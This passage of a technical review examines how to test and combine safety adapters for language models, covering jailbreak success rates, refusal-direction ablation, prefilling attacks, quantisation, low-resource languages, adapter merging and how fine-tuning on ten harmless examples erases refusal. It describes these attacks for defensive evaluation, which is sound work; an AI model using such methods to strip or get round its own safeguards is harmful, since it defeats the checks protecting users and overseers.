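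The last test measures ordinary ability and should include tasks that require long answers. Augmented refusal training lowered Llama 3 8B's average score on six multiple-choice tests by only 2.1 points, from 61.2 to 59.1, but its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Passing this test shows that any loss of ability is acceptable on the tasks tested, not that the model is safe.

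### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose an adapted model gives no harmful answers to 310 questions from StrongREJECT. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, and the questions are independent draws from some larger set, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³¹⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/310), or about 0.0096. A model with a true rate above 0.96% would have produced at least one harmful answer in more than 95% of such tests. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that. At 0.96%, a million such requests would produce about 9,600 harmful answers.

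The limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of prompts, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers. Coalson and Hong use a more cautious two-sided interval. For 200 prompts with no harmful answers, it gives an upper limit of 1.9%, compared with 1.5% from the formula above.

The limit applies only to prompts like those tested, and attackers look for different ones. Applying the same jailbreaks to more questions doesn't help much. A developer who applies four jailbreaks to each of the 310 questions has 1,240 prompts but learns little about how the model would respond to a fifth jailbreak.

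### Fail-closed alignment and the rank-128 adapter

Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal training fail-open, because suppressing one internal mechanism is enough to make the model answer. They propose fail-closed alignment, in which other mechanisms can still produce a refusal if any one is suppressed.

They train the model in ten rounds, each with three steps:

1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
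2. Remove that direction, and those from all earlier rounds, from the model's activations on harmful prompts. If the columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles that span these directions, each activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests despite the removal, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The model can't use its old refusal directions to lower the training loss, so it has to learn another way to refuse. Users run the finished model with nothing removed, so all of its refusal mechanisms are available.

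The method made refusal more redundant. In a fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers removed just the newest direction in each training round, removing all ten afterwards raised the rate to 97%.

They also trained rank-128 adapters on all the linear layers. These adapters amounted to about 5% of the model's parameters. The table gives attack success rates for two models before and after this training. The first three attacks were tuned to the model under test.

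| Attack | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after | Granite 4.1 8B before | Granite 4.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix found using gradients | 46.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak templates evolved by software | 19.0% | 0.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 27.0% | 1.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 10.6% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 7.5% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
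| Rearranged words | 61.0% | 3.0% | 73.5% | 1.5% |

Neither model became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look harmful. Compliance on XSTest rose from 94% to 96% for Qwen and from 94% to 100% for Granite.

Coalson and Hong compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The two methods were within about 0.6 points of each other on both attack success and accuracy. The adapters complied with more harmless requests, 97.2% against 95.2% on Llama and 94.4% against 86.1% on Gemma. These figures give the 50 XSTest prompts as much weight as the 1,000 ordinary requests, so two XSTest prompts could account for the whole difference on Llama. The difference on Gemma is more convincing because it would take at least seven XSTest prompts to produce it. The training data also included 200 other XSTest prompts, so the models may be worse at recognising harmless requests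 from an unfamiliar collection than these results suggest.

Fail-closed training does not stop every attack. Some services let users write the beginning of the model's answer, so an attacker can begin the answer with apparent agreement. Across five models, the average success rate of this attack fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B it was still at least 83.5%. A developer who can't prevent users from writing the start of an answer should test for this attack separately.

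### What the extra rank buys

No experiment has yet isolated how raising an adapter's rank from 1 to 128 affects its resistance to jailbreaks. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got plain refusal from rank-1 adapters but did not test them against jailbreaks, so those adapters might have resisted some. Coalson and Hong tried only rank 128, and they also used different data and a different training method.

Even a rank-1 adapter has a separate pair of reading and writing directions in every matrix it adapts, so ten refusal directions don't require a rank of ten. A higher rank could still help the adapter recognise many kinds of disguise, although varying the rank between 4 and 20 made little difference in Mou and colleagues' ordinary refusal training.

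There is better evidence that the number of training rounds matters. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four strong attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round, with little change in compliance or accuracy. These runs used full fine-tuning. Testing the effect of rank would require repeating fail-closed training at ranks such as 1, 4, 16 and 128, with the same data and a separately tuned learning rate for each. If low ranks do as well as high ranks on direct requests but worse on adaptive attacks, the extra directions improve robustness.

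### Running a model with fewer loops

All of these tests assume that users get the model in the condition the developer tested. Operators often change that condition to save money, and Azizi and colleagues studied an unusually clear example.

They used recurrent-depth models, which apply the same block of weights several times. Each pass is a loop. If h_k is the model's internal state after k loops and x is the input, the next state is

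h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)

Ouro-1.4B normally runs four loops before it predicts a token. An operator can stop after two, which halves the computation without changing any weights.

The researchers trained three rank-16 adapters for Ouro-1.4B on the same mix of refusals, general instructions and mathematics, changing only the training objective. The standard objective scored the model's prediction after the last loop. The second scored a weighted mixture of the predictions after every loop, with weights from the part of the model that controls early stopping. The third scored the prediction after a loop chosen at random for each training example.

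| Training objective | Harmless requests refused, 4 loops | 2 loops | 1 loop | Harmful requests answered, 1 loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 15.0% | 15.1% | 40.0% | 27.0% |
| Last loop | 23.6% | 44.9% | 86.5% | 0.9% |
| Weighted mixture | 23.6% | 37.3% | 92.6% | 0.9% |
| Random loop | 17.6% | 27.5% | 58.5% | 0.8% |

Without an adapter, Ouro-1.4B became less safe when it ran fewer loops. With the standard adapter, it kept refusing harmful requests but refused most harmless ones too. A developer who measured only attack success would have concluded that the adapter worked perfectly at one loop.

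Training at random loop counts helped in all three pairs of runs with different random seeds. At one loop, the random-loop adapters refused 45% to 61% of harmless requests, compared with 87% to 92% for the standard ones. But one loop is hardly usable, because the adapted models solved only about 30% of grade-school mathematics problems there. The results at two loops matter more in practice, because the random-loop adapter still solved 66.7% of the problems. It also refused far fewer harmless requests than the standard adapter.

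This seems to happen because the model can distinguish harmful prompts before its refusal direction reaches its final form. In Ouro-1.4B without an adapter, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well after one loop as after four, but the refusal direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the final one. Training an adapter only on the last loop puts no pressure on it to make refusal selective any earlier.

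On another model, Huginn-0125, the standard adapter failed in the opposite way. The model answered 3.1% of harmful requests at the full 32 loops and 19.4% at four. With random-loop training, Azizi and colleagues kept that share at or below 4% at every loop count they tested, but the refusal gap at four loops was 0.38, compared with 0.45 for the standard adapter. The developer therefore has to measure both kinds of error at every loop count an operator might use.

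Most language models have no loop setting, and removing layers from an ordinary model is not equivalent to changing one. When Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two small models, mathematical ability fell before refusal did. These results are most useful as proof that an adapter can pass at one setting and fail at another with no change to any weight.

### Quantised models

A much more common change is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Eleven of the compressed versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of these, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two points or rose, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a version of Llama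 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by more than eight points.

Milder compression, using a different format with roughly five to eight bits per weight, did less damage, changing refusal by less than three points. Inspecting the models' internals could not replace testing them, because the refusal direction in every 4-bit version was almost identical to the original's (cosine similarity above 0.97).

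Quantisation can weaken safety, but according to *Silent Alarm* (2026) it can also strengthen refusal by accident, so over-refusal is worth testing again too. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites evidence that moderate compression may improve resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker can also build a model that becomes harmful only after someone quantises it.

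These results are for whole models, and there is no comparable measurement for a safety adapter. A developer might train an adapter on the full-precision base model, and an operator might then attach it to a 4-bit copy. The adapter would receive slightly different activations from those it was trained on. That might not matter, but Kadadekar's results show that a good quality score is not enough to rule out a problem. The developer should repeat the refusal, jailbreak and look-alike tests on the exact compressed model that users will get.

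### Other languages

A safety adapter trained and tested in English may also fail in other languages. *Minionese* reports tests of three models on harmful requests in 18 languages. With translation alone, Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in widely used languages, such as English and Spanish, to over 70% in those with less training data. It reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Every answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

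Training in more languages can make attacks in languages other than English less successful. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) used DPO to retrain two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. One training set was in English only, and another covered 12 European languages equally. After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 0.05% in English but 19.8% in Slovenian. After training in all 12 languages, its rate in Slovenian was 1.5%, and its average over six lower-resource languages was 0.8%, compared with 9.1% after English-only training.

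The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model gave the opposite result. Its average in the same six languages was 3.3% after English-only training and 6.0% after training in all 12. The multilingual training set was also twelve times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of the amount of data.

There is little evidence on adapters themselves. *Safety Kernel* (2026) describes adapters restricted to neurons that matter for safety in several languages. These adapters lowered attack success in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, none of which the researchers had used to find the neurons.

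Whether an adapter trained in English works in another language probably depends on how well the base model recognises harmful requests in that language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from English or Belarusian worked broadly in other languages, so an adapter may be able to produce refusals in a language it wasn't trained on, but it still has to detect the harm. In *Minionese*, a simple classifier could detect harmful requests from the models' activations even in languages such as Hindi, where the models often failed to refuse. An adapter might be able to use that signal to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the later layers, so an adapter would have a weaker signal to use.

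The developer should test harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble them, in every language the service supports. Harmful requests should also be tested in some languages it doesn't support, because an attacker can choose the language. Fluent speakers should check a sample of the translations and of the automatic judge's decisions, since the judge may be less reliable outside English.

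## Setting the adapter's strength and combining it with other adapters

The tests in the previous section apply to a safety adapter running alone at full strength. Many services also load a task adapter, and two adapters that work well separately can interfere with each other when combined.

### Adding two updates

When a model runs with a safety adapter and a task adapter, each adapted matrix becomes

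W' = W + λ_s Δ_s + λ_t Δ_t

Here Δ_s and Δ_t are the two updates, each equal to its own (α/r)BA, and λ_s and λ_t set their strengths.

Software can compute this sum exactly by placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices. This method, called concatenation, gives one adapter whose rank is the sum of the two ranks. Linear merging instead adds the matrices first and multiplies afterwards:

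(λ_s B_s + λ_t B_t)(λ_s A_s + λ_t A_t)

Linear merging takes weighted sums of the safety and task adapters' A and B matrices separately, so multiplying the merged matrices produces the cross terms B_s A_t and B_t A_s. Through B_s A_t, an input that should activate the task adapter also triggers the safety adapter's output, an effect neither adapter was trained to produce. Multiplying also squares the weights, so a weight of 0.5 leaves only a quarter of each adapter's own update.

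To see how a task update can cancel a safety update, suppose the adapters affect just two numbers. The first pushes the model towards refusal and the second towards well-formed code, and the model refuses when the first reaches 1. On a harmful request for code, the safety adapter adds (2, 0). The task adapter's training rewarded answering every request, so it adds (−1.5, 2). With both weights at 1, the total is

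(2, 0) + (−1.5, 2) = (0.5, 2)

The model therefore writes the harmful code. Raising the safety weight to 1.25 would bring the first number back to 1 and restore the refusal. Without the task adapter, a safety weight of 0.5 would have been enough.

Suppose the task adapter adds (0, 2) instead, at right angles to the safety adapter's (2, 0). The total is (2, 2), so the model refuses the harmful request and keeps its coding skill for harmless ones. Orthogonal updates can still fail through dilution. If a developer adds a third adapter and gives each a weight of one third, the first number falls to 0.67 and the model answers the harmful request, even though none of the adapters pushes against refusal.

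### Why orthogonal weights can still interfere

Developers often check for interference by measuring the overlap between two updates' weights. For rank-1 updates, each made of a row a and a column b, the overlap is

⟨Δ_s, Δ_t⟩ = (b_s · b_t)(a_s · a_t)

This overlap is zero whenever the reading directions, a_s and a_t, are at right angles, even if the writing directions oppose each other. The adapters that cancelled above could therefore have had zero overlap. Suppose an input's first number measures harmfulness and its second measures how much it concerns code. The safety adapter reads only the first, so a_s = (1, 0), and the task adapter reads only the second, so a_t = (0, 1). A harmful request unrelated to code, (1, 0), activates only the safety adapter, and the model refuses. A harmful request for code, (1, 1), activates both, and the total is again (0.5, 2). Testing only with harmful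 requests unrelated to code would miss this failure.

Low overlap between two adapters doesn't show that they have learned different things. Chance would produce it, just as it would produce low overlap between an adapter and the base model's weights. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on different documents and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0066. Two adapters that received identical training signals but started from different random A matrices would score even lower, at about 0.0018.

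Evidence is mixed on whether making adapters more orthogonal helps when merging them. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged adapters lose significant accuracy as they become less orthogonal. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how much each adapter can change the base model's strongest directions, which cut the average performance loss after merging from 20.24 points to 5.42. But *PermDoRA* (2026) found that geometry-based merging methods did not substantially reduce interference. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) forced adapters to be strictly orthogonal and found that this did not keep their concepts separate.

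*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the overlap between ordinary adapters grew with their rank, apparently because a high-rank adapter can align with more of the base model's dominant directions. This may give developers another reason to choose the lowest rank that meets the safety target.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference in the model's predictions instead of its weights. They trained rank-16 adapters for code, mathematics, safety and other tasks on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. If two adapters don't interact, the combined model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) should be

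ℓ_add = ℓ_a + ℓ_b − ℓ_0

where ℓ_a and ℓ_b come from the model with one adapter and ℓ_0 from the base model. They measured how far the real predictions were from this, as a share of how far they had moved from the base model's.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share was higher for code with safety than for code with mathematics, by 6.0 points on coding prompts, 7.6 points on general instructions and only 0.1 points on mathematics prompts. The same two adapters could therefore interfere on one kind of input and not on another, as in the two-number example.

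The difference also depended on the prompt format. It was 6.9 points on a set of public coding prompts, 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the template used to train the adapters, and 12.5 in an unfamiliar chat template. A companion study attributes the drop to 0.3 to a change in the denominator, not to weaker interaction. Tests in the training format can therefore miss interference that appears in the format a service uses. These measurements concern next-token predictions, so they don't show how many refusals a given amount of interference would prevent.

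### Weighting safety against a task

Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, tested weighted sums on Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained a task adapter on 30 examples that taught the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent", which greatly weakened its refusals. They trained a safety adapter on up to 30 harmful requests paired with refusals, some blunt and some more conversational. Both adapters had rank 8, and the weights added up to 1:

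W' = W + (1 − λ)Δ_t + λΔ_s

GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

| Safety weight λ | Task weight | Harmfulness rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 44.2% | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44.0% | 3.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40.0% | 2.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32.9% | 2.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0% | 1.14 |

General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, held up at a safety weight of 0.4, but the model began refusing harmless XSTest prompts. A weight of 0.3 gave a better balance on XSTest but left about a third of the answers highly harmful. The fusion did not damage summarisation in a test on 64 articles.

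A threshold would explain the sudden drop between 0.3 and 0.4. In the two-number example, weights of λ and 1 − λ make the refusal number 3.5λ − 1.5. That number rises steadily with λ, but the model's behaviour changes all at once when the number reaches 1, at a λ of about 0.71. A developer should therefore test closely spaced weights and choose one that isn't close to the drop, in case a small change elsewhere moves the threshold.

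The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the safety adapter. Raising λ also weakened the obedience adapter, and Gudipudi and colleagues did not report a run with that adapter alone at 0.6. GPT-4 also rated some refusals as harmful because they began with a declaration of obedience, which the obedience adapter had taught the model. If that declaration disappeared at λ = 0.4, the rate of harmful ratings would have fallen even if the model refused no more often.

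They had first tried keeping the task weight at 1 and changing only the safety weight, but MMLU scores fell as the safety weight rose. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found a similar drop when merging four adapters one after another on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and scaling the updates by 0.5 brought it back to 70.5%. The same scaling could push a safety adapter below its threshold, so skill scores alone aren't enough to choose the weights.

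### Merging four adapters at once

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, tried to prevent interference between adapters during training. LoRI is a version of LoRA that leaves each adapter's A matrix at its random starting values and trains only B. The random A matrices read from directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the adapters' updates are nearly orthogonal. A sparse version also freezes 90% of the entries in B.

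The LoRI paper trained rank-32 adapters for Llama 3 8B on language understanding, mathematics, code and safety. The safety data was a general instruction set with 2,000 safety instructions added. The paper then merged the four adapters with equal weights and compared LoRI with ordinary LoRA. Three of the merging methods used for ordinary LoRA first delete part of each adapter. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest entries, TIES does the same and also resolves sign conflicts, and DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest.

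| Adapters and merging method | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics | Code, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRI, each adapter alone | 92.8% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| LoRA, each adapter alone | 91.6% | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| LoRI, concatenated | 86.6% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| LoRI, linear | 85.9% | 53.8% | 60.3% |
| LoRA, concatenated | 84.4% | 57.8% | 22.3% |
| LoRA, linear | 79.4% | 54.1% | 23.3% |
| LoRA, TIES | 77.8% | 24.0% | 51.7% |
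| LoRA, magnitude pruning | 74.4% | 50.3% | 42.4% |
| LoRA, DARE | 74.1% | 48.9% | 53.5% |

The best safety score after merging was 86.6%, so the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 13.4%. LoRI beat ordinary concatenation by a large margin on code but by only 2.2 points on safety. DARE had the best code score of any ordinary LoRA merge but the worst safety score.

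Near-orthogonality did not prevent the loss of safety, probably for two reasons. Equal weighting weakens every adapter (the sparse version used a weight of 0.3 for each). Adapters with random reading directions can also still respond to the same input, because almost any input has some component along all of those directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging isn't enough where a service needs strong safety guarantees, and recommend training on safety first and the task afterwards.

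### Three newer designs

Three designs from 2026 combine adapters with more control than a fixed weighted sum allows. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes Buffer-and-Reinforce, which protects the customer's adapter during training and then adds a safety adapter. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) reuses one safety adapter across many task models and adjusts its strength in each layer. *CLEAR* sets the strength separately for each prompt.

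| | Buffer-and-Reinforce | SafeGene | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 5,000 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, plus harmless requests | 3,000 safety examples, then 64 harmful and 64 harmless for each task model | 261,559 prompts, about half of them harmful |
| Models | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B, Qwen3 1.7B, GLM-4 9B, Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 7B |
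| Main baselines | Ordinary fine-tuning and eight defences | Three other methods for restoring safety | Full fine-tuning and an adapter that is always on |
| Cost | 30 minutes of preparation on an A100 GPU, then 15 seconds per customer for merging | One training stage per model family, then a short adjustment per task model | About 5 hours of training for Llama on a GH200 GPU, plus an extra pass over each prompt |

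### Buffer-and-Reinforce

This design is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful examples. The company first trains a buffer adapter that makes the model answer harmful requests. It then freezes the buffer, leaves it attached, and trains a second adapter on the customer's data. Because the model already gives harmful answers, harmful examples in the data produce little error and teach the second adapter very little. The company removes the buffer after this training.

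The company also trains a safety adapter in advance to make the model refuse even with the buffer attached. Training it only on refusals made the model refuse everything, so Ham and colleagues added harmless requests with ordinary answers. The final weights are

W' = W + ½[Δ_u + (I − cQQᵀ)Δ_s]

Here Δ_u is the customer's update, and the columns of Q span the output directions it uses. The term cQQᵀ removes a fraction c of the safety update's overlap with those directions. The best setting was c = 0.1, which leaves 90% of the overlap, so the final updates are far from orthogonal.

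The main experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1,000 customer examples, of which 900 were grade-school mathematics problems and 100 were harmful requests with harmful answers. The harmful score is how often an automatic judge flagged answers to harmful requests.

| Buffer during training | Safety adapter added | Overlap reduced | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | 75.2% | 68.4% |
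| Yes | No | – | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| No | Yes | No | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 21.8% | 56.6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.7% | 74.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8.4% | 77.5% |

With the buffer in place, plain averaging gave the lowest harmful score. Reducing the overlap improved mathematics by 3.5 points but raised the harmful score by 3.7. Without the buffer, reducing the overlap more than doubled the harmful score, because the customer's adapter had already absorbed harmful behaviour and the method protected this along with the mathematics. The safety of an orthogonal merge therefore depends on the safety of the adapter it protects.

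The full method beat the eight other defences on both measures. One of them, SafeLoRA, projects the customer's update onto directions linked to safety. It had a harmful score of 26.0% and an accuracy of 72.8%. In a separate comparison, Ham and colleagues applied a similar projection using their own safety adapter's directions, which gave a harmful score of 18.0% and an accuracy of 63.3%. Accuracy was poor because this projection deleted almost all of the customer's update.

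The advantage over other ways of merging the same adapters is less clear. One such method, LoRA-LEGO, had a lower harmful score, 6.4%, with 74.2% accuracy. Accuracy was measured on 1,000 test problems, so chance could account for some of the difference. The design also remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. Two attacks in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 27% and 20% of the time.

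### SafeGene

Wang and colleagues wanted a safety adapter that developers could reuse whenever they update a task model. They first weakened a safe model by training it on 320 harmful examples, then trained a rank-64 adapter that made the weakened model imitate the original. They kept the 70% of layers whose activations responded most to harmful inputs relative to harmless ones.

To use the adapter on a new task model, a developer freezes it and trains one strength per layer. In layer ℓ, the weights become

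W'_ℓ = W_ℓ + Δ_t,ℓ + α_ℓ Δ_s,ℓ

Each α_ℓ starts at 1. Training adjusts it to encourage safe answers and preserve ordinary ones, with a penalty for moving far from 1 and another that shrinks strengths towards 0. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, training adjusts only about 20 numbers.

The researchers tested five models on four tasks, such as classifying news and answering yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning for the tasks raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy hardly changed, at 90.06% before and 90.12% after. The reduction in attack success rate ranged from 21.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 points on Llama 3 8B.

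On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with SafeGene, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 36.8% to 40.6% for the three baselines. Most of this benefit came from the safety adapter itself, not from adjusting the strengths. With every strength left at 1, the attack success rate on one of the benchmarks was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. Under a different judge, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models gave harmful answers to 80 of 2,400 requests, or about 3%, and SafeGene reduced that count to 11. Results improved under both judges, but the remaining risk appears large under one and small under the other. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

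The headline figures also don't show that Buffer-and-Reinforce is safer than SafeGene. Both papers tested Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from BeaverTails with the same judge model. But the model's harmful rate before any fine-tuning was 19.2% in one paper and 40.7% in the other, so their test conditions must have differed.

### CLEAR's gate, from risk score to scaled update

CLEAR adds a small network, called a gate, that estimates how risky a prompt is and sets the safety adapter's strength to match. Suppose a user asks for a convincing phishing email and presents the request as dialogue for a novel. The system handles the prompt in three steps:

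1. It runs the prompt through the base model with the safety adapter off, and collects the internal activations from three middle and later layers.
2. The gate averages these activations and turns them into a score g between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is 0.9.
3. The system runs the prompt again with the adapter on. Each adapted matrix now computes Wh + 0.9Δ_s h for its input h, and the system keeps the same score for every token of the answer.

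In the two-number example, the safety adapter adds 2 to the refusal number at full strength. A gate score of 0.9 reduces this to 1.8, and the model refuses. If the fictional framing makes the gate give a score of 0.3 by mistake, the adapter adds only 0.6 and the model writes the email. The opposite error causes over-refusal. If someone asks how to recognise a phishing email and the gate gives a score of 0.8, the adapter adds 1.6 and the model refuses a harmless request. The system doesn't update the score while the model answers, so it can't correct either mistake.

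Each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and some of each kind are disguised. The gate learns to match the labels and to score harmful prompts well above harmless ones. At the same time, a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices learns safe responses from only the harmful prompts. The table compares the gated adapter with the base model and with an adapter that is always on.

| Model and adapter | Attack success on HarmBench | Harmless look-alikes refused | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU |
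|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

On Llama, the gate preserved most of the mathematical ability that an always-on adapter would have removed, but it did not preserve the MMLU score. On Gemma, the gated adapter refused more than twice as many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones as the always-on adapter did, even though avoiding such refusals is one of the gate's main purposes.

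The gate worked better on larger models. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a randomly chosen harmful prompt got a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 78% of the time, compared with 96% on the 7-billion-weight model. Even on the 7-billion-weight model, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.24, so the gate must still be applying the safety adapter at substantial strength to many harmless prompts.

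The gated version took about 56% longer to train than the always-on adapter on Llama, and more than twice as long on Gemma. The gate is small, with about 2.1 million parameters for Llama and 0.66 million for Gemma.

The main experiments had no separate task adapter. If the first pass includes one, it could shift the activations that the gate reads. A developer who adds a task adapter should measure the gate's scores again with it loaded.

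### Testing the combination that users get

A developer has to test the exact combination that the service runs, with the same adapters, strengths, merging method and prompt format, because adapters that pass separately may still fail when combined. Combining adapters can also bring out unintended behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging made models reveal traces of their reasoning. Someone could even design adapters that are harmful only in combination.

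Testing each adapter alone is still a worthwhile first step. In *Audit Before You Merge*, including one defective adapter in a set of four raised the loss in mathematics from 10.5 points to 21.7. A developer who had not tested the adapters separately might have blamed the whole loss on interference.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With one safety adapter and n task adapters, a service that loads one task adapter at a time has n combinations to test. If users can load any selection of task adapters, there are

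2ⁿ − 1

combinations with at least one. Ten task adapters give 1,023, and allowing three strengths for the safety adapter raises this to 3,069. At the roughly 2,300 prompts per adapter suggested for the rank sweep, testing the 1,023 combinations at a single strength would take about 2.4 million. Updating one task adapter would mean repeating the tests for 512 of them, and updating the safety adapter would mean repeating them all.

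Few developers have the resources to do this, so a service should offer a short list of tested combinations and reject the rest. Results from pairs can help developers decide what to test first. Zhu and colleagues made eight predictions about which new pairs of tasks would interact more, and all eight were right. But the predictions covered only the rough order of the pairs, so they aren't enough to certify an untested pair, let alone a set of three.

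*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average. If nine adapter combinations have an attack success rate of 1% and a tenth has a rate of 40%, the average is 4.9%, far below the rate that users of the tenth face.

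## Checking whether safety survives further fine-tuning

Combining adapters leaves the safety adapter's weights unchanged, but further fine-tuning either changes them or adds new weights trained without regard to safety. Most of this fine-tuning has a harmless purpose, such as teaching a model a hospital's terminology. Even training on harmless data can weaken refusal, so the developer has to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

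### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

Task data usually consists of requests followed by helpful answers, so it does nothing to maintain refusal of harmful requests. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer. Because the same weights handle harmless and harmful requests, the model can also become more likely to answer harmful ones, even though the data doesn't require this.

Suppose g_task is the gradient of the loss on the task data, and g_ref is the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_task, which changes the refusal loss by approximately

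−η (g_task · g_ref)

If the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the refusal loss point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and a fine-tuning step raises the refusal loss. The opposition is strong for harmful training examples and may be slight for harmless ones, but even a slight effect can build up over many steps.

A new task adapter trained on top of a frozen safety adapter can still cancel its effect. If a developer instead continues training the safety adapter on task data, that training changes its low-rank matrices, A and B, directly.

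### Ten harmless examples

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed that cheap adapter training could be used to deliberately undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. *Skin-Deep*, by Lee and colleagues, tested whether harmless training could have a similar effect, using examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with, by number of training examples.

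| Model | Before training | 5 examples | 10 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples brought compliance to between 94% and 100% in all seven models. Mistral was already unsafe and Llama partly so, but the other five had complied with at most 4% of the requests beforehand. The 68% for Gemma is an average of three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%.

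The judging method makes these figures hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues detected compliance using Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, together with a search for particular strings in the answers. Their separate refusal test gave a very different result for the same model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama complied with 30% of the requests in the compliance test but refused only 14% of those in the refusal test.

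In the example answers, the original Gemma model opened with a refusal, but after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples it opened with phrases such as "Sure, here is a guide". This is good evidence that refusal had broken down, but weaker evidence that every answer would have been useful to someone with harmful intentions.

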